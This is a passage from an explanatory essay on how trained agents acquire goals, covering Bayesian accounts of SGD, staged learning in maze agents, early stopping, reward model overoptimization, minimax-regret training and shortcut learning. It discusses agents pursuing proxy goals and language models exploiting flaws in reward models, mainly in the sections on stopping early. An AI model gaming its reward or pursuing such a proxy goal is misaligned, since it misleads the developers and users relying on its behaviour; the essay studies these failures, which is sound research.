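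The resulting mouse almost always finds the cheese in training mazes, unless the starting agent was extremely unlikely to go to it. It may want cheese, or it may want to reach the corner and have learned some exceptions. Similarly, a language model might give a well-rated answer because it wants to help, because it wants to please the rater, or out of habit. The formula increases the probability of that answer by the same factor in each case. To infer goals from outputs, an observer needs to know which goals produced which outputs in the starting model and how the network generalizes the change.

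Developers can get a similar effect without an explicit penalty by stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that in practice KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. This may be because, under the natural gradient, the shares of the agent with two goals after a time t have the same form as the KL-penalized optimum, with t in place of 1/β. In this idealized case, stopping after 10 units of time has the same effect as a penalty with β = 0.1.

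Korbak and colleagues describe their Bayesian account as preliminary. It concerns the best possible model, which a real network may be unable to represent or training may fail to reach. They also mention, without explaining it, that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence when Bai and colleagues trained language models from human feedback in 2022. The formula for π* gives this relation if the rewards of the starting model's outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The average reward then rises by σ²/β and the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. The pattern is therefore compatible with the Bayesian account, but other explanations may also fit it.

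### Does gradient descent behave like a Bayesian learner?

Elliott and colleagues prove their formula only for networks that can represent an optimal policy, and only when no trajectory can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. The second condition holds if each action has a fixed result, as in the mazes. It fails if a gate on the shortest route opens at random, because a mouse that finds the gate open earns more than the best expected reward. The proof also requires smooth functions throughout, which strictly speaking excludes the network in their own experiments, because it uses a common component whose graph has a kink.

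For a solution that is the best in its neighbourhood but not the best overall, the theorem also requires the variation in the regret estimate to shrink along with the excess regret near that solution. The theorem's other conditions guarantee this for an optimal policy but not for a corner-seeker, where it would need to be checked. The worked example assumes it holds.

Even where the theorem applies, it describes an idealized learner. Elliott and colleagues say that nobody has established precisely how their posterior relates to the results of SGD. They use the theory to predict that training will move in sudden steps from simple policies to more complex ones with less regret, and they found this in their experiments. They also cite similar findings for small autoencoders and for transformers, the type of network behind language models. These results support the general idea that training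 trades off regret against complexity, but they don't determine the rate.

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters, while a single SGD run ends at one setting. So a Bayesian posterior has to be compared with many SGD runs, or with one run that keeps moving. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) uses one run. With a constant step size, SGD first approaches an optimum and then bounces around near it, because each batch of data gives a slightly different gradient. With suitable hyperparameters, the distribution of the points it visits approximates a Bayesian posterior. This result is little help in predicting which of several distant solutions, such as corner-seeking and cheese-seeking, SGD will reach.

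*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a condition for a broader match between SGD and posterior sampling. If SGD's noise were equally strong in every direction and the same everywhere, SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics, which samples from a posterior by adding random noise to gradient steps. The strength of the noise would act as a temperature, with the true posterior at a temperature of 1. A higher temperature would make a given difference in regret count for less. So even if SGD did sample in this way, the exchange rate would depend on the amount of data and on settings that affect the noise, such as step size and batch size.

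Reinforcement learning seems especially unlikely to meet that condition. Updates shrink towards zero as an agent settles on one action, so the noise depends heavily on what the agent has already learned. A corner-seeker that has stopped exploring could therefore stay one for much longer than a Bayesian learner would.

The most direct test comes from ordinary image and text classification. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained the same small network a million times, from different random starting points, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each run used 10,000 training images and ended when the network classified all of them correctly. They then recorded how each trained network labelled 100 new images. There are 2^100 possible sets of labels, coincidentally the same number as in Carlsmith's toy case. A network of this kind could in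 principle produce any of them while still classifying every training image correctly.

The Bayesian method amounts to picking the network's parameters at random many times and keeping only the networks that classify every training image correctly. Doing this directly is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues used a mathematical approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. SGD and the Bayesian method agreed closely. The same few dozen sets of labels accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for each of these sets typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error rate on the new images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian method. The researchers found similar agreement for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of SGD, though smaller differences remained that depended on the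 training settings. They also note that other researchers found larger differences when they sampled networks of finite width instead of using the approximation.

This is good evidence that random choice of parameters is a fair first guide to what SGD finds among solutions that fit equally well. It doesn't test how SGD trades fit against simplicity, because Mingard and colleagues compared only networks with no training errors. Their Bayesian method gives zero weight to a network that misclassifies even one training image, so no amount of prior weight can make up for a single error. Their networks also learned from a fixed set of labelled examples, so none of them could miss a better solution by failing to explore. And a discrepancy of up to a factor of ten matters little when the odds are hundreds of millions to one, but it could exceed the factor of 7.4 produced by a reward difference of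 0.2 at β = 0.1.

One could measure the exchange rate for goals directly by training large groups of mice, varying from group to group the share of mazes in which the cheese is away from the corner, and counting the corner-seekers in each group. If the exponential form is right, the log-odds of cheese-seeking should rise linearly with that share, with slope c. Elliott and colleagues needed about three hours on a single graphics card for each run in their mazes, so a few hundred runs would be feasible. That would be enough to distinguish an exchange rate of 10 from one of 1,000, at least for mice.

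## Which goals remain when training stops early?

Training often ends while reward could still rise. A developer may run out of money, decide that the agent is good enough, or worry that more training would do harm. The agent may then have a goal that longer training would have replaced. Judging how likely this is requires knowing the order in which training produces goals.

### How the mouse changes during training

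Elliott and colleagues followed this order in their walled 11-by-11 grid. The mouse sees the whole grid and moves one cell up, down, left or right. An episode ends when it reaches the cheese or runs out of time. They trained the mouse with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method that makes each action more probable in proportion to the discounted reward that followed it. They used no baseline (a typical reward subtracted from the one received), so an episode in which the mouse never found the cheese had no effect on the network.

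They varied the share α of episodes with randomly placed cheese (0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7) and the discount factor γ (0.97, 0.98 or 0.99). For each of the twelve combinations, they trained 14 or 15 mice from different random starting points, for about 8,100 gradient steps each.

The mice improved in jumps, with long periods of little change between them. Early in training, a mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese were. Later it took a shortest route to the corner, going through the cheese if one of the shortest routes did. Finally it went straight to the cheese.

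The table shows these stages at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. Elliott and colleagues estimated complexity using the local learning coefficient, and the figures are averages over 25 runs. The rewards and regrets follow from the grid layout, assuming the mouse obeys each rule exactly.

| Behaviour | Average reward | Regret | Estimated complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts up and left | 0.35 | 0.51 | 28 |
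| Heads for the corner, taking cheese on the way | 0.49 | 0.37 | 126 |
| Goes to the cheese | 0.86 | 0 | 329 |

Regret falls as complexity rises because a mouse must distinguish more situations to earn more. A drifting mouse can ignore everything it sees, so its network only has to output the same two probabilities everywhere, which many parameter settings do. Heading for the corner efficiently requires the network to detect the walls and any cheese in the mouse's own row or column. Finding cheese anywhere requires it to compare the mouse's position with the cheese's in every direction, which takes precise values for more parameters. Selection also contributes, because a learner that trades regret against complexity gains nothing by moving to a solution that is both worse and more complex. The solutions it passes through therefore tend to get better and more complex together.

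Complexity can also fall with little change in behaviour. During the last stage, the complexity estimates declined gradually in every run, while the mouse behaved much as before. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as training producing simpler representations of the same policy.

If a developer stopped the run mentioned earlier after 2,000 steps, when the mouse was still heading for the corner, they would have a competent agent. It takes efficient routes and finds the cheese in about 58% of training episodes. But when the cheese is on a random cell, it succeeds only 29% of the time, because it never goes down or right. It earns 57% of the best possible reward, a much worse fit than the corner-seeker in the earlier example, which scored 0.98. An observer who knew only the two goals' rewards would probably have ruled out the corner goal.

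A developer who knew that a score of 0.86 was possible would see that something was wrong. One can calculate the best score exactly in the grid, but in most real tasks nobody knows it, so a curve that has been flat at 0.49 for a thousand steps could easily look like the limit of the task.

The middle stage doesn't always occur. With γ at 0.99, no mouse went through it when α was 0.6 or 0.7, and with γ at 0.98 and α at 0.7 some mice skipped it. They went directly from drifting to seeking the cheese, so stopping early would have left either a drifter or a cheese-seeker. Where the stage did occur, its starting time followed a simple rule, to within about 9%:

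steps before corner-seeking ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

Raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 delays corner-seeking by about 755 steps, probably because a drifting mouse wastes moves by bumping into walls, and wasted moves reduce the discounted return less when γ is closer to 1. The mouse then gains less by learning to walk efficiently to the corner, and may first learn to seek the cheese.

### An unfinished policy or a different one?

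According to what Elliott and colleagues call the standard view, a policy that hasn't converged is a rough draft that more training would refine and extend into the final policy. Their own view is that it may be a different solution, which a Bayesian learner would prefer at that amount of data because it is simpler. The standard view implies that an agent whose training stopped early wants roughly what a fully trained one would want but is worse at getting it. If Elliott and colleagues are right, the agent may instead competently pursue a different goal.

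The long plateaus and sudden changes support their view, as does a test on 23 runs showing that complexity doesn't rise linearly as regret falls. That result makes it less likely that the complexity estimate is just another measure of reward. They also estimated complexity using only mazes with the cheese in the corner, where corner-seeking and cheese-seeking are equally good. The change from one to the other often still showed up as a spike or bend in the estimates, although these varied much more between runs.

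But the standard view is also partly right. Whenever the cheese is up and to the left of the mouse, the corner-seeker already does what the cheese-seeker will do. The final policy keeps this behaviour and adds the other directions. In a few runs, the same skill seemed to spread to new cases. The researchers found an intermediate stage in which the mouse behaved perfectly in about half of the positions, for instance whenever the cheese wasn't to its right.

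The claim that a Bayesian learner would prefer corner-seeking at that point in training is harder to accept. Going from drifting to corner-seeking adds 98 units of complexity and removes 0.14 of regret, or about 700 units of complexity per unit of regret removed. Going on to cheese-seeking adds 203 units and removes 0.37, or about 540 per unit. Because the second step adds less complexity for each unit of regret it removes, a learner with enough experience to justify the first step already has enough to justify both. With these averages, the free-energy formula implies that an ideal learner would skip corner-seeking and switch directly to cheese-seeking after about 5,000 trajectories, roughly half of what the mouse collects for a single gradient step. Yet 23 of the 25 mice went through all three stages.

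The complexity estimates are noisy and the formula leaves out smaller terms, so this doesn't refute the theory. The theory also correctly predicts the direction of the exceptions. Raising α or γ makes the first step less worthwhile relative to the second, and the mice that skipped the middle stage were those with high α and γ. But the calculation suggests that the stages in this experiment also depend on how the mouse explores. Once it nearly always moves up or left, it rarely finds cheese below it or to its right, and unsuccessful episodes have no effect on the network. A corner-seeker could then persist because it reaches such cheese too rarely to learn from it, even though the better solution would already be worth its complexity.

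Under either explanation, a half-trained agent may not yet have the goal that best fits the training objective, and may have a simpler one instead. The explanations suggest different remedies. If the mouse has had too few successes, better exploration might end the plateau without much more data.

### Do language models learn in stages?

The reward curves of language models usually look smoother than the mouse's. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). They described its progress with an S-shaped curve:

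R − R0 = (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of test problems the model solves after an amount of computing C, R0 is its starting score, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run and closely predicted the second half. When B is about 2, as in one of their comparisons, a run that stops at three times C_mid achieves 90% of the possible gain, and one that stops at ten times C_mid achieves 99%.

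The ceiling A depends on the training method. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. A curve that has levelled off therefore shows that more training with the same method would add little, but the regret, measured against the best achievable reward, may still be large.

A smooth average can also hide jumps on particular tasks. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training on a mixture of short and long reasoning problems. At first the model almost never solves the long ones, and its few successes are mostly lucky guesses, which teach it little. Meanwhile, practice on the short problems keeps improving skills the long ones need, even after scores on the short ones level off. Once the model can solve some long problems properly, its score on them rises quickly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025)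 found similar long plateaus followed by sudden success in models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, on tasks that included writing code to simulate bouncing balls.

These jumps are in skills, and they don't by themselves show that the model's goal changes at a jump, as the mouse's apparently did. A language model also begins reinforcement learning with many strategies it has learned from text, whereas the mouse's network began from scratch. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after training on mathematics, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The model used an average of 3.24 different approaches per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that didn't appear among the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though the original model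 may have used some of these approaches on rare occasions.

So training mostly shifted the balance between approaches the model already had. If goals behave the same way, stopping early should leave a mixture of goals closer to the starting model's, rather than a new, simple goal like the mouse's. The observer should then rely more on what the model was like before reinforcement learning. This is a guess about goals based on evidence about problem-solving methods, and a model can change its method without changing its goal.

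A flat curve can have several causes, which imply different things about the agent. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) distinguishes saturated runs from stalled ones by looking at groups of answers to the same problem. In a saturated run, the answers in a group still vary in quality, but their average has reached its ceiling. In a stalled run, the groups become unanimous early, leaving nothing to compare. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links many plateaus to a loss of variety in what the model tries, and reports that preserving variety allowed further gains.

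New training situations can also restart progress. *RLVE* (2025) continued training a small model whose scores had levelled off after more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score by 0.49 percentage points, while 1,100 GPU-hours in new environments raised it by 3.37 points. Some runs end before scores level off. In *PRISM* (2026), scores in mathematics and programming often kept improving after hundreds of steps.

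It seems safe to conclude that language models often finish reinforcement learning with reward still to be gained. There is less reason to think that they passed through or stopped at a stage with a distinct goal. These studies measured scores and problem-solving methods. An experiment like the one with the mouse would have to test models from several points in training in situations where two candidate goals call for different actions.

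### Stopping on purpose

Developers sometimes stop training early because they don't trust the reward. In training from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when training optimizes too strongly for such a model's score. To avoid collecting huge numbers of human judgements, the researchers used a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of people and trained other reward models on its choices. As a model was trained against one of these reward models, its gold-standard score first rose and then fell, even though it was still being rewarded for its answers.

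How far training can safely go depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reward model has seen M comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, they prove that the average gain in true quality is at most:

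σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence from the starting model. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give the reward model no information about any others. Training can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant answer that appeared in the comparisons. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

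Training should therefore stop when K is around ln(pM). With p set to 1 for simplicity, the second limit is a K of about 7.6 for a thousand comparisons and about 14.5 for a million, so a thousand times more data less than doubles the distance worth travelling. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with much smaller reward models and a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters, which stood in for people, as a model did in the 2022 work. The rule explained at least 97% of the variation in the results.

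The reward alone doesn't show when to stop training. *EvalStop* (2026) simulates healthy training jobs and jobs in which the model exploits its reward, and finds that the training loss never rises in either, so the loss can't separate them perfectly. It proposes testing the model regularly on outside tasks and stopping when the scores get worse. Another approach is to look for signs of exploitation during training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model when a detector found such signs gave better answers, as judged by GPT-4, than training with a KL penalty.

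If developers deliberately stop training early, an observer has reason to give less prior weight to goals whose advantage is in earning the last bit of reward. Suppose the goals "give helpful answers" and "give answers that the reward model scores highly" lead to the same behaviour at first, and the second earns more only after the model has found the reward model's mistakes. If training stops before then, the second goal's better fit has had little chance to affect the result.

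This protection depends on the mistakes being harder to learn than the task, and some are easy to learn. Elliott and colleagues point out that a reward model may favour longer answers, and a language model could learn to write at length long before it learns to judge quality. Stopping early would then preserve the proxy goal, much as stopping after 2,000 steps preserves the mouse's preference for the corner. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes agreement with human preferences as typically best early in training. This suggests that late exploitation is the more common problem, but a general pattern wouldn't rule out an early flaw in a particular reward model.

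### Too little training overall or only in some situations

An agent can be undertrained on the whole objective or only on part of it. The corner-seeking mouse at α = 0.6 is undertrained on the whole objective, since it fails in more than 40% of all training episodes. Its average reward is low, so anyone who knows roughly what a good score is can tell that training is incomplete.

Training can also be complete for most situations when it has hardly begun for others. Khatri and colleagues had their model attempt each problem 16 times and reinforced the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, the problem contributes nothing to the update. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts on about 85% of its visits to that problem, and one that solves it 0.1% of the time will do so on about 98%. Unless practice on other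 problems helps, the model may barely learn to solve these problems by the time it has nearly reached its best performance on the rest.

The recommended recipe also drops a problem permanently once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. This raised the highest performance that training could reach, because training concentrated on problems the model could still learn from. But training no longer directly corrects any remaining failures on the dropped problems. If those failures are the cases where a proxy goal and the intended goal differ, training on other problems has to correct them.

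The average score is a poor guide to undertraining of this kind. If the situations an agent hasn't learned make up 2% of training, they can lower an average on a scale from 0 to 1 by at most 0.02, which Khatri and colleagues found to be about the margin of error in estimating a run's ceiling. The agent could therefore fail every time in those situations while its curve levels off where forecast, without the developer seeing any sign of it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which concerns learning from fixed data, predicts that a training example's influence changes during training and peaks when the network moves from one stage to the next. If this also holds for reinforcement learning, a few distinguishing situations might matter much more at one point in training than at another, so their effect could depend on when the agent meets them as well as how often.

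## Why can a poorly fitting goal survive long training?

Training rarely finds the best policy. It usually ends at one that is close to the best, which may still have the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent this with an optimization tolerance, ε. Training with tolerance ε may end at any policy whose regret, its shortfall from the best possible expected reward, is at most ε. A tolerance of 0.02 therefore allows a corner-seeker that fails in 2% of mazes, but a tolerance of 0.01 does not.

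The tolerance describes where training ends up but doesn't explain why. Training may have had too few updates or noisy ones, or it may have reached a solution that no small change improves.

### A wrong goal within the tolerance

The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns an agent that moves from training to deployment, where it meets a different mix of situations. Distinguishing situations make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. In each of them, at least one of the best ways of pursuing the proxy goal earns more than C below the best possible reward. Total reward in any situation lies between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal in deployment as well as any policy could, and for which:

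reward of π in training ≥ best possible − ε

reward of π in deployment < best possible − βC

Suppose α and ε are both 0.02, every maze in deployment is distinguishing, and C is 0.9. Then some policy is acceptable because it loses at most 0.02 in training, but it loses more than 0.9 in deployment.

The proof constructs such a policy. The agent can see the whole maze, so its policy can follow a separate rule in each one. In every distinguishing maze, it pursues the proxy goal in a way that loses more than C. In every other maze, it pursues the proxy goal in any of the best ways, all of which are also best for the intended goal. In training, it loses nothing in a share 1 − α of the mazes and at most 1 in the rest, so its total loss is at most α, which is within ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the mazes.

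The theorem proves only that a wrong goal is possible. The policies within 0.02 of the best also include a perfect cheese-seeker, a cheese-seeker that gets lost in 2% of mazes, and a mouse that ignores cheese only in the bottom row. The theorem gives no reason to expect one of these policies over another, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of it.

A sharp tolerance is also a simplification. It treats a regret of 0.019 like a regret of 0, whereas in the exponential formulas any regret counts against a goal. Real training probably falls between the two, with some pressure against small regrets that is sometimes too weak to matter in the time available.

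The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary. A proxy goal that loses only a little in each distinguishing situation can stay within the tolerance even when α is well above ε.

### How rare is too rare?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether agents learn the proxy goal under ordinary training, in this case domain randomization, which draws new mazes from a fixed distribution throughout. They trained agents in three kinds of maze, each on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls, and set α to 0, 1 and values from 0.00001 to 0.1. They then tested the agents on a set of distinguishing mazes.

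| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing mazes needed to learn the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse uses one key to open each chest. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so a mouse that values keys too highly still does fairly well. The distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, and there the same mouse wastes time collecting keys it can't use.

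Below these shares, the agents were still competent. They did well in ordinary mazes, and in distinguishing mazes they were good at reaching the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they needed. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in the game CoinRun, so the required share evidently varies a good deal between tasks.

With α at 1%, the mice in Cheese in the Corner learned to go to the corner even though more than 15,000 training episodes had randomly placed cheese. Training lasted 200 million steps and each episode lasted at most 128, so there were at least 1.5 million episodes.

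The training method tolerated a poorly fitting goal more in one environment than in another. The two cheese environments used the same settings and the same number of steps, but one needed about ten times as many distinguishing mazes. Part of the difference may come from the rules. Reaching the dish ends the episode, while a mouse that reaches the corner can still wander onto the cheese, so pursuing the corner loses slightly less reward.

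A further experiment shows that the goal the mouse learns depends on more than reward. The mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used only one grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing mazes were very rare. Adding copies made the mice much more likely to learn the proxy goal. The copies make the dish easier for the network to use, but they contain no new information and don't change the reward of any route, so the two goals fit exactly as well as before.

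Longer training helped slightly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with three runs per setting, and only in Cheese on a Dish, where ordinary training was most robust. With α at 0.001, mice that had learned the proxy goal after 200 million steps gradually stopped pursuing it with further training. With lower values of α, extra training brought diminishing returns, and even 1,500 million steps didn't match what most of the regret-based methods described below achieved in 200 million.

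The number of episodes from the distinguishing set may help explain this. By a rough count, 1,500 million steps with α at 0.001 include at least 12,000 such episodes, close to the minimum of 15,600 for 200 million steps with α at 0.01. Both amounts were about enough. If the number of distinguishing episodes is what matters, an α of 0.0001 would require roughly 15 billion steps. But this can't be the whole explanation, since a similar number of episodes was not enough in Cheese in the Corner.

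### Making a poor fit cost more

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the situations the agent trains in. Under the minimax regret objective, an adversary, a second part of the training program, chooses the mix of mazes in which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. An agent that seeks the corner would therefore keep facing mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

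Their second theorem concerns any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. For such a policy, whatever the mix of mazes in deployment:

reward in deployment ≥ best possible − ε

The regret in deployment can't exceed the regret in the worst mix of mazes, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment mix. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0, because an agent that sees the whole maze can take the best route in every maze. So the regret in deployment is at most ε. The converse also holds, since a policy within ε of the best in every possible mix has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

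The change affects how well the wrong goal fits, but leaves the reward function and the two goals the same. If the adversary uses only mazes in which the corner-seeker fails, the fit of "go to the corner" drops from 0.98 to 0, which no reasonable tolerance would allow. The theorem also doesn't establish what the agent wants beyond its behaviour in these mazes. The agent could still learn any goal that calls for nearly the best behaviour in every maze the adversary can use.

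The guarantee depends on finding situations that distinguish between goals, being able to train in them, and giving correct rewards there. It also assumes that training can get close to the minimax optimum, which is harder than doing well on average. If the adversary is only approximately right, the bound gets worse in proportion to its error.

It matters that the adversary selects for high regret rather than low reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that minimized reward. For most values of α, about 80% of the mazes it collected had walls cutting the mouse off from the cheese. No policy can get any reward in such a maze, so the mouse learned nothing there and performed badly everywhere. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary that measures regret correctly gains nothing by choosing it.

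In practice, the adversary has to search for high-regret mazes. One method, robust prioritized level replay, samples mazes from the ordinary training distribution and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the mazes it keeps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined each method with two ways of estimating regret. The practical estimate is the highest reward any version of the agent has earned in a maze minus what the current agent earns. The ideal estimate replaces that highest earned reward with the exact best possible reward, which can be calculated in a small grid but not in most real tasks.

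All these combinations produced cheese-seekers in Cheese in the Corner with α at 1%, where ordinary training had failed. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive α, down to one distinguishing maze in 100,000. Robustness required more computing time, with a run in the two cheese environments taking about 80 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 40.

The weaker combinations still failed when distinguishing mazes were very rare, because an adversary can't keep a maze it has never found. When α was 0, ACCEL could succeed if its edits moved the cheese to random positions, but not if they only moved walls and the mouse's starting point. Some mice that did well overall still regularly failed to collect the cheese in certain positions.

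In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom earns a high reward by chance in the distinguishing mazes, so the highest recorded reward, and therefore the estimated regret, is too low. The adversary then fails to select the mazes it should. Using exact regret solved this problem, which suggests that the failure comes from estimating regret, not from the objective.

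Training can also stall when the agent can't see everything. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be in either of two identical boxes and the mouse may open only one. No policy can have a worst-case regret below 0.5, so an adversary may keep choosing this puzzle even if the mouse has a regret of 0.3 in ordinary mazes that it could learn to solve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this problem and proposes an objective that keeps improving the policy in other situations once worst-case regret is as low as possible. Training with this objective kept making progress where training with the ordinary adversary stalled. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' analysis, hidden information weakens the second theorem by an amount that depends on how much regret is unavoidable in the worst mix compared with deployment.

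### Features that are easy to use

Ordinary classification is a cleaner test of the effect of the extra dish grids, because it involves no exploration. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. Predictivity corresponds to fit, and availability is one source of inductive bias.

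Hermann and colleagues trained networks on generated examples with two features. The core feature indicated the correct class 90% of the time. The shortcut was less reliable, but they multiplied its size so that it took up more of the input. When they enlarged it enough, networks relied mainly on the shortcut. They also compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier, which weights each feature by how informative it is. When the shortcut was 85% reliable and 64 times as large as the core feature, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear networks showed little of it.

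Their theory, for a simplified network with one hidden layer, gives a simple rule. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the feature's amplification and μ is a measure of its predictivity, defined so that a standard normal variable falls below μ with probability equal to the feature's reliability. A reliability of 90% gives μ = 1.28 and one of 85% gives μ = 1.04. The less reliable feature should therefore dominate once it is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation uses several approximations, so this is a better guide to the form of the trade-off than to the point at which a real network would switch.

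The effect also appears in more realistic images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier to recognize types of birds in pictures where the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy fell sharply on pictures whose background was associated with the wrong label, much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy.

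Newer work supports this general account, with some qualifications. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks quickly learn the features that vary most across the raw data. It tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where colour matched the label 90% of the time and accounted for about a quarter of the variation between images. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so the two properties are hard to separate in practice. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another in the same image.

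A network's preference for easy features can depend on its activation function, the simple nonlinear operation applied inside it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. Ordinary networks relied mostly on the digits, which were the simpler feature, but changing the activation function could shift the preference towards either part. With enough training, however, the networks came to rely mainly on the simpler feature. When relying on a shortcut causes no errors on the training data, more training can strengthen that reliance.

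These classification results show that a classifier can rely on an easier feature instead of a more predictive one, even when every example comes with feedback. They don't show that it would still do so after unlimited training on unlimited data. In the mazes, the corner is always in the same place, so a network can learn to go there without locating the cheese. That may be why the corner goal survived with shares of distinguishing mazes that were large enough to remove the dish goal.

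### What more training can cure

When the agent sometimes finds the better behaviour but rarely meets situations that distinguish the goals, more training should eventually help, though slowly. In the simple model of two competing goals, a rare goal grows slowly because it seldom guides the agent. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a related result for individual prompts. If a language model's answers to a prompt all earn about the same reward, the expected update from that prompt is close to zero, even if the reward is far below the best possible. The size of that update is at most proportional to the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation.

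A mouse shows the same effect in a distinguishing maze. If it reaches the cheese in one attempt out of 1,000, its average reward is 0.999 below the maximum, but the standard deviation is only about 0.03. Razin and colleagues found many prompts of this kind in three of seven datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5. In controlled experiments, training could be extremely slow even with sufficient exploration. Raising the learning rate or encouraging more varied answers didn't solve the problem. A short phase of imitating good answers worked better. For some datasets, using 1% of the prompts in this phase achieved 96% of the reward reached by using all of them. A few demonstrations may therefore raise reward more than continuing the same training for much longer.

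Longer training doesn't help an agent that never tries the better behaviour, unless something else changes what it tries. Even many distinguishing mazes don't help a mouse that always goes to the corner, because all its attempts at them fail alike. Adding such mazes therefore makes them less rare but doesn't make the agent explore. A regret-based adversary has the same weakness if it estimates the best achievable reward from the agent's own successes.

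Training can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. More training of the same kind can't fix this. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) prove that this can happen in a simple regression problem, where a network learns to predict numbers. The network starts with very small weights, and early in training its units turn towards a few directions determined by the data. With enough data, it then settles close to the best straight-line fit, however many units it has, even though other weights would fit the training data better.

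Here, stopping short of the best training score helps, because the extra score would come from fitting random errors in the data. The result also doesn't transfer directly to goals, since the simpler solution in that case is close to the true pattern, while corner-seeking is wrong. It does show that training a network to the end doesn't guarantee the highest score, even if the network is large enough to achieve it.

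What an agent learned earlier can have a similar effect. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then trained most of them to reach a second object. When the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value that feature more strongly and learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. A mouse that already gets nearly all its reward by going to the corner may likewise learn little about cheese. But the shared feature reliably predicted reward in both stages, so the experiment doesn't show that a goal can survive when it reduces reward. A long plateau doesn't prove that training has reached a local optimum either, since most of the mice that Elliott and colleagues trained eventually stopped heading for the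 corner.

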